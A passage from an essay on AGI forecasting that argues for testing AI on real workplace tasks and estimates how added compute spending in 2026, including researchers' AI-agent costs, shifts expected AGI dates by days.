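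The best way to close the gap would be to test AI on more real work. Epoch AI's method is slow and expensive because people must grade each result, but testing AI on even a few dozen tasks from law firms, hospitals and factories could show more about how close AGI is than spending another hundred billion dollars on data centres.

### Money for the next advance

The other exception is that investment pays for future AI development, so it remains relevant to forecasts even after accounting for measurements of today's AI. If AI had exactly the same abilities now in two worlds, but companies tripled their compute every year in one and stopped expanding in the other, forecasters should expect AGI sooner in the first. This holds even if nobody in either world has private information.

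AI research agents may strengthen this effect. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in the autumn of 2026, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A laboratory needs months to find and hire a good human researcher, but if it can rent more AI researchers within minutes, extra money may turn into research much faster. Limited compute for experiments could still slow this research, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast of a slowdown.

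Forecasters already expect compute to grow quickly, so spending should change their AGI dates only when it differs from what they expected. In 2026 the four largest spenders raised their plans from $690 billion to about $730 billion, an increase of 6%. Suppose the extra $40 billion all went into AI compute and raised the total stock by 6%. Effective compute now grows about 12-fold a year, so laboratories gain 6% in about nine days, and the extra spending would bring AGI closer by about that long.
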